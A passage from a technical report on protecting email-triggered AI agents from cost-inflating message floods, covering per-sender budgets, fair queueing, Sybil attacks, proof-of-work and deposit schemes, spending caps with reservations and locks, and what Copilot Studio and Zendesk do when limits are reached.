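Like any other message limit, a bucket that counts messages doesn't limit how much each message costs. Nine ordinary emails cost the retailer $1.80, but nine that each cause a $4 run cost $36, and both senders stay within the limit. The retailer can fix this by making each permit worth one cent of agent work. A sender's bucket might hold up to 100 permits and refill at 100 a day, and a 20-cent run would use 20 of them.

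The program doesn't know what a run will cost until the run ends. If it waits until then to subtract permits, a script that sends 50 emails within a second can start 50 runs, because every check shows a full balance of 100 permits. The retailer then pays $10 or more.

The program therefore has to reserve permits before each run and correct the amount afterwards. Suppose the retailer stops any run that reaches 50 cents. The program subtracts 50 permits when a run starts and, if the run costs 20 cents, gives 30 back. A sender with a full bucket can have two runs in progress at once. If each costs 20 cents, a third email has to wait until both have finished, because the first to finish returns only 30 permits and the third run needs 50.

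Reserving the maximum makes customers wait even though most runs cost far less. The retailer could instead reserve 20 permits, the typical cost, and let five runs start at once. If all five reached the 50-cent limit, they would cost $2.50 and leave the sender 150 permits below zero. A regular customer would then wait a day and a half for the balance to return to zero, but a stranger would avoid the wait by switching to a new address. It therefore makes sense to reserve the typical cost for customers the retailer knows and the maximum for everyone else.

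The corrections also need usage figures that arrive quickly. Microsoft totals credit use only once a day, so a deployer on Copilot Studio would have to count the actions itself during the run. If a run crashes before the program receives its cost, the safe choice is to keep the whole reservation.

### Fair queueing

Any fixed budget is sometimes too strict. On a quiet day, a customer with twenty real questions may have to wait while the agent is idle. *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) addresses the same problem in network gateways, which pass packets of data from one line to another. Most gateways at the time sent packets in order of arrival, so a single source that sent fast enough could take almost all of a line's capacity.

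Nagle had earlier proposed giving each source its own queue and having the gateway send one packet from each queue in turn. A source that sent too much then only lengthened its own queue. But a source with long packets still got more of the line's capacity than one with short packets, just as a customer with expensive requests gets more from a budget that counts messages.

Demers and colleagues wanted the shares to satisfy a standard called max-min fairness. Nobody gets more than they ask for, and within that limit, the smallest share is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Suppose the retailer has $10 of agent work to share among four senders whose emails would cost $1, $2, $4 and $20. An equal split would give each sender $2.50. The senders who need only $1 and $2 get their full amounts, and the other two split the remaining $7 equally, at $3.50 each.

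To approach this result, the gateway gives every packet a finish number and always sends the packet with the lowest number next. For a sender's packet i, of size P_i,

F_i = max(F_(i−1), R) + P_i

Here F_(i−1) is the number given to the same sender's previous packet. R is the amount of service each busy queue would have received so far if the gateway could serve them all at once, a bit at a time.

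Suppose the retailer counts cents of agent work instead of bits, and a script has queued 1,000 emails that each need a 20-cent run. Their finish numbers are 20, 40, 60 and so on. After the agent has handled five of them, R is 100 and the script's next email has the number 120. A customer now sends an email that also needs 20 cents. Its number is 100 + 20 = 120, so it waits behind at most one of the script's emails, although 995 are already in the queue. If the customer's request needed 60 cents, its number would be 160 and it would wait behind two or three. A gateway can measure a packet before sending it, but the retailer has to estimate P and recalculate the sender's later numbers when it learns the real cost.

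Fair queueing doesn't reduce the agent's total work, though. If the retailer's platform can start any number of runs at once, no queue forms and the agent processes all 1,000 emails immediately. Fair queueing helps only once the retailer limits how much work the agent does in an hour, which requires a cap on total spending.

The effect of a per-sender limit also depends on what counts as a sender. Demers and colleagues saw drawbacks in every choice. Giving each source an equal share leaves too little for a file server, which has good reason to send a lot. Giving each program on a machine an equal share encourages people to start more programs. They settled on pairs of source and destination, though they acknowledged that a malicious source could get unlimited capacity by writing to many destinations. All the retailer's mail goes to the same destination, so a stranger would have to send from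 many sources instead.

### One stranger with many addresses

Multiplying sources is easy with email. If a stranger has k addresses, each address has a quota of q runs and a run costs c on average, the stranger can cost the deployer up to

k × q × c

Suppose the retailer sets a quota of five runs a day for each address. A flood of 20,000 emails from 4 addresses can then start only 20 runs, which cost $4. But the stranger chooses how many addresses to use. If the same flood comes from 4,000 addresses, each sends only five emails, so every email starts a run and the flood costs $4,000, the same as without a quota.

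Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, a name from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur studied networks in which computers with no prior contact must decide whether two identities belong to different machines. He argued that they can't do this reliably at any realistic scale without a trusted authority to verify identities.

One way to test newcomers is to give each identity a task that takes up most of a machine's resources, such as a computing puzzle. This works poorly because, as Douceur proved, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can always present ρ identities. If the puzzle is easy enough for a customer's old phone, a server fifty times as fast can pose as fifty customers. Douceur also proved that unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker can pass it under any number of names, one after another.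 This second result is worse for an inbox, because customers write whenever they have a problem and the retailer can't test them all together.

Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of new ones.

Zendesk's verification link has the same gap. It shows that somebody reads each mailbox, but not that a different person reads each one.

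### Using up someone else's budget

If the retailer trusts the "From" line, a budget for each address also lets a stranger cut a customer off. A script can send five emails in the customer's name and use up the quota before the customer writes that afternoon. Shutting out 100 customers this way takes 500 emails, and the retailer pays $100 for the runs, an amount it might not notice. Without a quota, the emails would cost the same, but the customers would still get answers.

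Email authentication prevents most of this if the retailer counts only mail that passes against a customer's budget. Some genuine mail also fails, so the retailer can treat mail that fails as coming from an unknown sender. Anyone can type a customer's address into a web form, as in the fake-ticket campaigns, so a ticket should count against the customer's budget only after the customer has signed in or clicked a link.

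Outside programs submit messages to OpenClaw with a hook token, a kind of password that, according to the documentation, is "not an authenticated sender identity". All the mail from one Gmail inbox can arrive under the same token, so a budget attached to the token would be shared by everyone who writes to that inbox. The documented limits cover failed logins, the size of a submission and the number of items in a batch, but not the work that one sender can cause. A deployer can add a budget for each sender with custom code, which OpenClaw allows to inspect each email and drop it before a run starts.

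### A shared pool for unknown senders

The main remedy for unlimited addresses is to give each known customer a separate budget and have all unknown senders share one. A stranger then gets no more from the retailer by using 4,000 addresses instead of four.

Suppose 300 of the retailer's 400 genuine messages come from known customers, and the retailer sets the pool for unknown senders at $40 a day, enough for 200 runs. On the day of the flood, the known customers cost their usual $60 and the unknown senders cost at most $40, for a total of at most $100 instead of $4,080.

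The other 100 genuine messages are among 20,100 from unknown senders, and the agent can handle only 200 of these. If the junk arrives evenly and the retailer picks messages regardless of content, the agent will answer about one genuine message (200 × 100 / 20,100). If the script starts at midnight and the retailer handles mail in order of arrival, the agent may answer none. Refilling the pool gradually, as a token bucket does, at least leaves some runs for the afternoon.

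The retailer can answer many more genuine messages by putting the classifier from the earlier example in front of the pool. The classifier lets through 5% of the junk and 98% of the genuine mail, so 1,000 junk messages and 98 genuine ones compete for the 200 runs, and the agent answers about 18 of the genuine ones. Classifying all 20,100 messages costs $40.20. If the retailer added that money to the pool instead, the agent would answer about two genuine messages.

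Fair queueing can also divide the pool, with one queue for each email domain. Suppose 60 of the 100 genuine senders each use a different domain, the other 40 use one large webmail provider, and the junk comes from 19 domains. The 60 single messages all get answers. The other 20 domains get seven runs each from the remaining 140, so 7 of the 40 webmail users also get answers, bringing the total to 67 genuine senders without any classifier.

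A stranger can defeat this division by sending from 4,000 domains, in which case only about three genuine messages get through. At $10 each, the domains would cost $40,000. Sending the junk from mailboxes at the webmail provider would be cheaper. The 60 people with their own domains would then still get answers, but the 40 webmail users would have almost no chance of getting one.

### Address, domain, account or customer

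The retailer still has to decide what makes a sender known and which identifier to attach each budget to. The best choice of identifier depends mostly on how much it costs a stranger to get another one.

| Budget belongs to | What a stranger needs for another budget | Effect on genuine senders |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Another address, often free | A person with several addresses gets several budgets |
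| Email domain | Another domain, usually a few dollars a year | Everyone at a large mail provider shares one budget |
| Account | Another registration | People who can't sign in have no budget |
| Paying customer | Another purchase | People who haven't bought anything have no budget |

Of these limits, only a budget for each paying customer can make an attack both unprofitable for the attacker and harmless to the deployer. If the accounting company charges $30 a month and allows each subscriber $10 of agent work, a stranger who buys 4,000 subscriptions pays $120,000 to use $40,000 of work. The protection is weaker if the attacker uses stolen cards, because the company may have to return the money. The budget can also grow with what the customer pays, so that a firm with 200 employees gets more than the $10 allowed to a sole trader.

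All four options rely on an outside authority, such as a domain registrar, mail provider or card issuer, to make identities scarce. Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change by such an authority can undermine a system that relies on it. His example was a change to internet addresses that would have weakened the identity checks in a file-storage network.

At Atomic Mail, a mail provider for AI agents, an agent can open an inbox by solving a puzzle that takes a server about 30 seconds, with no card, domain or human test, according to Analytics Insight's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Email*. At that rate, one server could open 4,000 inboxes in about 33 hours. Atomic Mail also gives each inbox a reputation score, which affects how much it can send. Another provider, Agent.email, lets an agent sign itself up but restricts the inbox until a person claims it with a one-time code, according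 to a forum post by adisingh13 (2026), *Show HN*. A deployer that gives each address its own budget therefore depends on the rules of mail providers it may never have heard of.

### Making the sender pay

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring computation rather than payment for each email. The sender's computer has to solve a moderately hard problem, which they called a pricing function, before the recipient's mail program will accept the email.

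A pricing function must take noticeable effort to calculate but very little to check, and calculating thousands of answers must not take less effort per answer than calculating one. For example, finding a square root modulo a prime number 1,024 bits long takes roughly a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one. The problem depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a sender can't reuse an answer. Dwork and Naor also let recipients exempt frequent correspondents, much as the retailer separates known senders from unknown ones. An approved bulk mailer could pay a fee for a shortcut, and the fee could go to the recipients.

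Adam Back later invented Hashcash independently. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial number, and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of that text. It keeps changing the trial number until the hash begins with enough zeros, and each extra binary zero required doubles the average work. Microsoft's Penny Black project accepted computing time, puzzles solved by people, or money from senders. Its researchers also worked on puzzles that depend on memory speed, because a task that took a 2004 desktop computer ten seconds could take a handheld one an hour. With memory puzzles, the slowest machines took only about four times as long as the fastest.

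### The problem of hijacked machines

The best-known objection comes from Laurie and Clayton's *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), which calculates how hard the puzzle would have to be to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email. Spammers already sent much of their mail through other people's infected computers, and could make those computers solve the puzzles too. If spammers controlled a million machines, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to limit each machine to about 250 emails a day.

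That limit seems generous for the average computer, which sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. But in records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average in a day. Many people also switch on a computer just before they write, so Laurie and Clayton looked at hourly limits too and found that the scheme could inconvenience up to 13% of legitimate users.

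The numbers are worse for a company that pays for agent runs. Laurie and Clayton wanted to limit spam across the whole internet, but an attacker needs only 20,000 emails to run up one retailer's bill. Even with the 346-second puzzle, about 80 hijacked machines could send those in a day. A puzzle also couldn't cost the sender nearly as much as a run costs the company. Laurie and Clayton estimated that a spammer's own machine costs a dollar a day, so a sender would have to compute for almost five hours to spend the 20 cents that a run costs.

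Several people tried to rescue proof of work by requiring more work from suspicious senders. Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, proposed a puzzle whose difficulty depends on the sender's record. New senders and anyone whose mail a filter has recently identified as spam get the hard puzzle. The puzzle becomes easy after 14 acceptable emails. In a simulation where the hard puzzle took 350 seconds and the easy one took 10, spammers needed an average of 349 seconds per email and legitimate senders needed 52.

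That result assumes a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of genuine mail, a figure Liu and Camp took from vendors' claims. The best of the four language models in the phishing comparison above wrongly flagged 4.7%. At that rate, a legitimate sender would face the hard puzzle for about half of all emails, and the average would rise to nearly three minutes. The rule for newcomers would also work poorly for a support inbox, since a customer who writes twice a year would need seven years to reach the easy puzzle. Keeping a record for each mail server instead of each person would help customers of large providers.

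Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter suspects. This spares most honest senders, but the scheme can be no better than the filter.

Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, gave a different reply in 2009 emails reposted as *proof of work tokens and spammers*. Hal Finney had pointed out that networks of hijacked computers could easily get through filters of this kind. Nakamoto answered that if proof-of-work results became valuable, owners would expect their computers to earn money and would leave fewer of them idle. That might make hijacking easier to notice, but the value of the results would also give criminals another reason to hijack computers.

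Dwork came to agree that hijacked machines made the method unusable, according to a CircleID commentator who had spoken to her. When another member of a mailing list about email abuse recalled Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam by 2006, Clayton replied in *Why SPAM exists in 2017* (2017) that Gates had believed Penny Black would work, but that spammers had more resources than honest senders. A year later, Clayton allowed that the method could still make the least profitable spam not worth sending (quoted in Horsfall, 2018, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*). Even that benefit may not help the retailer, because an attacker who only wants to cause a loss isn't looking for profit.

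### Refundable deposits

Money is harder to steal unnoticed than computing time, and a deposit costs honest senders nothing if they get it back. *SPAM* (2011) describes a scheme in which bulk mailers post a bond and lose part of it for each complaint. Penny Black similarly let recipients of individual emails refund the sender's ticket.

If the retailer required a 25-cent deposit on each email from an unknown sender and returned it for every genuine request, 20,000 junk emails would cost the stranger $5,000, more than the $4,000 the retailer would spend on the runs. Sending them from 4,000 addresses instead of one wouldn't change the total deposit, so this is one of the few measures that work without identifying senders.

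But someone has to decide which messages deserve a refund, and the retailer would make money by calling a complaint junk. The bond scheme avoids this conflict by giving the forfeited money to an independent non-profit, so the recipient gets nothing towards its costs. Customers would also need a way to make very small online payments. Inventors had already proposed dozens of systems for this when MIT Technology Review's *A better way to squelch spam* (2004) discussed the idea, but ordinary email still has none built in. A customer whose parcel is missing may also not want to deposit even 25 cents to ask where it is.

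### New versions for agents

AI agents have revived both forms of payment. Atomic Mail's terms of service require agents to solve puzzles when they register, log in or perform high-volume operations. The puzzles use scrypt, an algorithm that needs a lot of memory. Most of the computing work falls on agents that create many accounts or operate at high volume, so an agent that sends an occasional email does very little.

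Captchainbox, which launched in July 2026, asks senders to prove some effort before they can reach an inbox. Its maker, felixdoerp, argued in *Show HN* that a carefully personalised email used to show that the sender cared, but AI has made such emails so easy to produce that they no longer mean anything.

BaseMail, a 2026 hackathon project listed by Chainlink, uses deposits so that senders of spam pay the recipients and good mail is free. Its agents prove their identity with a cryptocurrency wallet. Its reported usage was 49 agents and a little over 400 email events, far too few to show how it would handle a flood of messages or disputes over refunds.

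These descriptions come mostly from the services' makers, and none includes a test against hijacked machines. The services work best when both sender and recipient use them. A customer who emails the retailer from an ordinary mail program attaches no puzzle solution or deposit, so the retailer would have to reject the email or pay for it out of the shared pool.

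## Overall spending caps and what happens when they are reached

Even with filters and per-sender budgets, total spending can still grow as the number of senders grows. A daily spending cap prevents this by having the deployer's software refuse, delay or simplify further work once the day's spending reaches the cap. The cap holds only if the software stops spending in time, and many products that offer budgets or limits don't do this reliably.

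### Alerts, late checks and reservations

An alert notifies someone that spending has reached a threshold but doesn't stop the agent. According to Zendesk's *Managing your automated resolutions*, the company notifies a customer's billing administrator when the account nears its limit and again when it reaches the limit. Suppose the retailer sets an alert at $80, its normal daily cost, and the 20,000 junk emails arrive at a steady rate from midnight along with the genuine mail. The agent then costs $170 an hour, so the alert goes out before 12:30 a.m. If nobody reads it until 8 a.m., the retailer will have spent $1,360.

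Alerts also depend on a correct count. A reporting error at Zendesk inflated some customers' usage figures, so they were told too early that they had used 80% or 100% of their allowance (*Question about adjustments to my automated resolution usage*). The error didn't affect any invoices, but a cap that relied on the same figures could stop an agent that still had money left in its budget.

A late check adds up the cost after each model call and blocks the next call if the total has reached the cap. Spending can exceed the cap by the cost of any calls already in progress. One extra three-cent call hardly matters with a $150 cap, but hundreds of calls may be in progress during a flood of messages.

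As in the per-sender budgets, a reservation sets money aside in advance, but here the program makes one before each call, from a single balance shared by all senders. The program calculates the most the call should cost from the length of the input and the maximum output length set by the deployer. At $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, a call with 10,000 input tokens and at most 2,000 output tokens needs a reservation of 3.6 cents. If the model writes only 300 tokens, the call costs 2.24 cents and the program returns the other 1.36 cents to the budget. If the remaining budget can't cover the reservation, the program doesn't make the call.

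*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared these methods on an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Three existing tools limited the number of steps or turns, and two others checked the cost after each call. All five exceeded a two-cent cap in each of 30 trials, while Khan's own program, which reserved money first, never did. In a related test with a lower cap, one of the step limits let the agent spend almost 14 times the cap, because a limit on steps doesn't restrict what each step costs.

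Whichever method a deployer uses, the limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. TokenOps, Microsoft's cost-control system for agents, keeps the model out of enforcement entirely so that the agent doesn't decide whether to stop itself.

### Two runs and one counter

As with per-sender budgets, checking the balance before each run isn't enough if runs overlap. If the retailer has spent $149.70 of its $150 when two emails arrive at once, and each needs a 20-cent run, both runs can pass the check and bring spending to $150.10.

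| Step | What happens | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program checks the budget for run A, finds room for 20 cents and starts it | $149.70 |
| 2 | The program checks the budget for run B, finds the same room and starts it | $149.70 |
| 3 | Run A ends and the program adds its cost | $149.90 |
| 4 | Run B ends and the program adds its cost | $150.10 |

The retailer can afford to overshoot the cap by ten cents. But if 1,000 emails arrived together, each would be checked against the same remaining budget and approved, bringing total spending to $349.70.

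The usual solution is a lock, which makes the check and the reservation a single step that no other run can interrupt. The program then records $149.90 before run A starts and refuses run B because it would bring the total to $150.10. The program could also divide the remaining budget among the runs in advance, so no two runs draw on the same money.

Khan tested both solutions with three simultaneous calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. The cap was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and a call cost 23. Without a lock, all three calls started and spent 69 units, exceeding the cap in all 30 trials. With a lock or a divided budget, spending never exceeded the cap in 30 trials. Khan wrote the faulty program for the test and set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so the trials were nearly identical. They demonstrate the fault but don't measure how often it occurs in real software.

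The safe versions also did less work. They reserved 31 units for each call, so under the lock only one call could start, although the cap would have covered two. Dividing the budget gave each call 20 units, less than the reservation, so none started. When Khan raised the cap to 100, each call got 33 units and all three ran. A deployer that divides a small budget among many runs may therefore stop its agent even under a normal workload.

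The same fault can occur across separate programs. Microsoft found it while testing TokenOps with two agents that shared a budget of $2 for one run. Each agent kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 without failing a check. Microsoft moved the count to a shared ledger. Reading that ledger before every call takes time, so by default each program reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. The local copy may be slightly out of date, so spending can still go somewhat over the cap during a flood. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call.

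### When the reservation is wrong

A reservation that is too large makes the agent stop early. Khan's default method reserved about six times the real cost on average. In one trial, an agent with a five-cent cap completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only about four cents. More exact token counts brought the reservations close to the real cost but added one to two seconds to each call.

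A reservation that is too small can let spending exceed the cap. Reasoning models produce hidden reasoning tokens, which the deployer pays for but doesn't see in the answer. Khan reports that a model can produce 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and that the maximum output length doesn't always limit them. In the earlier example, a 300-token answer with 6,000 hidden tokens would cost about seven cents, almost twice the amount reserved. A deployer should check whether its provider's output limit includes reasoning. If it doesn't, the deployer needs to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning and include that amount in each reservation.

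The program also relies on the provider's usage figures to correct its balance after each call. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session exceeded it, by an average of 138%. Comparing the balance with the actual bill every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%, but this works only if the billing figures are up to date.

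### Sixty-three overruns

Alongside his tests, Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports, dated 2023 to 2026, in which agent software spent more than its user intended. Developers later fixed some of the faults, but only after users had paid for them. One user of Danswer, a program for searching company documents, reported spending about €2,000 in a few days. A user of the coding agent Claude Code lost $235 in four days because the program kept summarising its own history.

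Khan selected popular projects that either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about excessive cost, then searched their reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Because of this selection, the collection can show that the problem recurs in independently developed software, but not how common it is. It also leaves out closed products and any company that kept its losses private.

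Khan assigned causes to a larger set of 110 reports, which adds requests for budget features and developers' admissions that such features were missing. The most common cause was repeated retries (27 reports). Other causes included missing or incorrect cost figures (22), a history that kept growing (13), the lack of a working budget (12), and one agent passing work to others without controlling the total (11). A second reviewer agreed only moderately with these assignments, so the exact counts are unreliable.

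None of these cases is known to have begun with a stranger's message. Khan calls them benign overruns and treats denial of wallet as a separate threat. None of the summaries for the first 100 of the 167 entries in Khan's *token budgets catalog* (2026) lists outside mail as the cause of an overrun. The summaries are short and focus on the software fault, so they could leave out what started a run. In one entry, an OpenClaw agent session with no cap made 123 calls to an expensive model in 16 minutes, which cost $4.85, and the developers declined to change this. The deployer would pay the same amount if an email started a session like that.

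### How a cap turns a bill into an outage

A spending cap, even one that works perfectly, doesn't help the agent choose which messages to handle. With a flat cap of $150, the retailer's agent can handle 750 of the 20,400 messages on the flood day. If junk and genuine mail are evenly mixed, the agent answers about 15 of the 400 genuine messages. It reaches the cap 53 minutes after midnight, so customers who write during the day get no reply.

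The cap saves little if customers' messages are valuable. At the earlier figure of $10 for each lost message, the 385 unanswered ones cost the retailer $3,850. With the $150 for runs, the day costs $4,000, compared with $4,080 if the retailer had no cap and answered everybody. The cap is mainly useful in a larger flood. With 200,000 junk messages, the uncapped bill would be about $40,000, but with the cap the retailer could lose at most $150 plus the $4,000 value of a day's mail.

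The length of the outage depends on how often the budget resets. A cap of $4,500 a month allows the same total as $150 a day over 30 days, but a single flood day could use $4,080 of it. The remaining $420 would cover about five normal days, and the agent might then be off for more than three weeks. An hourly cap would shorten the outage more than a daily cap would, but $150 divided into 24 equal parts pays for only 31 runs an hour. If the retailer's customers write mostly during an eight-hour working day, they send about 50 messages an hour, so the cap would block some of them every day.

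Microsoft disables a prepaid Copilot Studio customer's agents when monthly use reaches 125% of the prepaid capacity. A small company that receives 40 emails a day, each triggering a run that uses 20 credits, uses 24,000 credits in a 30-day month, so one pack of 25,000 is enough. Its limit is then 31,250 credits, or about 1,560 runs. If the company has no pay-as-you-go meter, a script that sends that many emails on the second of the month could disable the agent for four weeks, because Microsoft resets usage only on the first.

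The company could buy another pack for $200 to restore its agent, but another 1,560 emails would use up that pack too. It could instead set up pay-as-you-go billing, which avoids the shutdown by charging for everything above the prepaid amount, including the flood of emails.

When an agent reaches its usage limit, Microsoft lets conversations in progress finish, rejects new ones, and emails an administrator. Someone who tries to use the agent may see the message "This agent is currently unavailable. It has reached its usage limit." An attacker who saw this message would know that the flood of messages had worked. Microsoft describes these replies for people who interact with an agent directly, so a customer whose email fails to start a run may get no reply.

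### Outages that spread to other agents

A flooded inbox can also disable unrelated agents that draw on the same credits. Copilot Studio lets an organisation divide its agents among environments, which are separate areas of its account, and assign credits to each environment. Environments without an allocation share the remaining credits.

In Microsoft's example, an organisation has 25,000 credits. Environment A has an allocation of 10,000, and environment D has 500 and a pay-as-you-go meter. B and C have no allocation, so they share the remaining 14,500. Microsoft disables their agents when their combined use reaches 125% of that, or 18,125 credits. If the support inbox is in B and the staff's holiday-booking agent is in C, about 900 emails to the support inbox would disable both agents. A's agents would continue as long as A had allocated credits left, and D would switch to pay-as-you-go.

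An allocation protects an environment from its neighbours, but doesn't by itself stop that environment from using up the credits they share. If the support inbox is in A and uses all 10,000 of its credits, it starts to draw on the shared 14,500. About 1,400 more emails would then disable the agents in A, B and C. Microsoft's billing guidance mentions a setting called "Draw from tenant pool", which suggests that an administrator can control whether an environment uses the shared credits. Leaving this off would be safer for an inbox that strangers can reach.

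### Pause or pay at Zendesk

By default, Zendesk's AI agents continue after the account reaches its limit on automated resolutions, and Zendesk charges for each extra resolution. The account owner can choose to have the agents pause instead. A company that never checks these settings therefore risks a larger bill with Zendesk, or an outage with Copilot Studio if it has no pay-as-you-go meter.

Resolutions cost more as overage than when bought in advance, according to Zendesk. But unused resolutions don't carry over to the next billing period, so a company that buys enough for the largest surge in messages it can imagine would waste most of them in a normal month.

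If the company chooses to pause, the work passes to its staff. In a chat, the AI agent gives only a default reply, which the company can set up to transfer the customer to a person. A Zendesk pause may interrupt chats in progress, whereas Microsoft lets them finish. For email, Zendesk stops the automatic reply that suggests articles but carries out the other actions in the same rule, and the customer's ticket stays in the system. Most features resume when resolutions become available again, although someone has to restart proactive messages by hand.

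The pause may also come too late. Because of Zendesk's 72-hour wait, fake questions that the agent answers by email on Monday don't count as resolutions until Thursday. During a sudden flood, the agent could answer far more questions than the limit allows before the pause begins. It is unclear whether the company would have to pay for the excess.

### Choosing what happens at the cap

A deployer that writes its own program has options besides paying or pausing. After the retailer's agent has spent its $150, 19,650 messages remain, about 385 of them genuine.

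The retailer could queue the excess messages for the next day. No message is lost, but the agent can handle only 750 a day. If it takes them in order of arrival, a customer who writes the next morning waits 26 days while the agent works through junk messages. A queue works better for a surge of genuine messages that ends quickly, or if known customers have a separate queue.

Switching to a cheaper model before the budget runs out makes the money last longer. Suppose the retailer pays by the token and the cheaper model costs four cents a run. If the agent switches after spending 80% of the cap, it handles 600 messages with the first model and 750 with the second. About 26 genuine messages get an answer instead of 15, which is still very few, and the cheaper model's answers may be worse.

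Microsoft's TokenOps also switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget, though its budget covers a single run. In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the budget rose from 67% to 96%. These results come from Microsoft's own tests of the whole system, so they don't show how much the cheaper model contributed. Microsoft also acknowledges that a cost cap can't detect whether an answer is correct.

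A fixed reply costs almost nothing because ordinary software can send it. If the payment page has failed, one prepared paragraph answers most of the 4,000 messages about it, and customers don't have to wait for the agent. But during a junk flood, the retailer would send thousands of replies, possibly to victims whose addresses were forged, so it should reply only to mail that passes authentication and follow Moore's rules for automatic replies.

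The retailer's staff could review the remaining messages. At five seconds each, this would take 27 hours and cost about $820 at $30 an hour, or just over $2 for each genuine message found. Staff would still have to answer the genuine ones. Human review therefore makes more sense after a filter has removed most of the junk.

Shutting the agent down uses no runs and is the right response if it is sending harmful replies or appears to be stuck in a loop. Microsoft's version keeps a halted run stopped until an operator resumes it. But Microsoft treats halting as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run causes the outage the deployer wanted to avoid. When an ordinary spending cap is reached, the retailer can refuse new runs and let those in progress finish, as long as it has reserved enough money for them. It can also leave the inbox open, so customers' messages are still there when the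 agent resumes.

### All the limits together

The retailer can keep the $150 cap and divide it in advance. It sets aside $60 for known customers, who send 300 of the 400 genuine messages and skip triage. The classifier screens all other mail on a budget of $50, and the messages it admits share a pool of $40.

On the flood day, the 300 runs for known customers cost $60. As in the earlier example of a screened pool, classifying the other mail costs about $40, and the pool's $40 pays for answers to about 18 genuine messages. In total, the agent answers about 318 genuine messages for roughly $140.

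| Arrangement | Genuine messages answered | Runs and screening | Total with $10 for each unanswered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 400 | $4,080 | $4,080 |
| Flat $150 cap | 15 | $150 | $4,000 |
| $150 cap with known senders, triage and a pool | 318 | $140 | $960 |

Of the 1,098 messages that pass the classifier, 898 don't get a run, and about 80 of these are genuine. An employee could check all 898 in an hour and a quarter, for about $37. That is less than 50 cents for each customer found, compared with more than $2 under the flat cap. The only genuine messages left unseen would be the two that the classifier wrongly rejected. Answering the 80 customers would take additional time.

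These results assume that known customers send their usual amount of mail, that strangers can't impersonate them, and that every run costs 20 cents. They also assume that the classifier keeps its earlier error rates and that the program picks among the admitted messages at random.

The share of known customers matters most here. Suppose only 100 of the 400 genuine messages came from people the retailer knew. Their runs would cost $20, and the retailer could add the $40 saved to the pool. The agent would then answer about 91 of the 300 genuine messages from unknown senders. In total, it would answer 191 genuine messages instead of 318, at almost the same cost. A company with regular subscribers can therefore protect its customers much better than a shop where most people buy once.

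In a larger flood of 200,000 junk messages, screening all the unknown mail would cost about $400, so the cap has to include the classifier's cost. The $50 for screening pays for 25,000 messages, and the rest wait unread. The retailer would still spend at most $150 and answer its 300 known customers, but only about two of the 100 genuine newcomers would get an answer that day.
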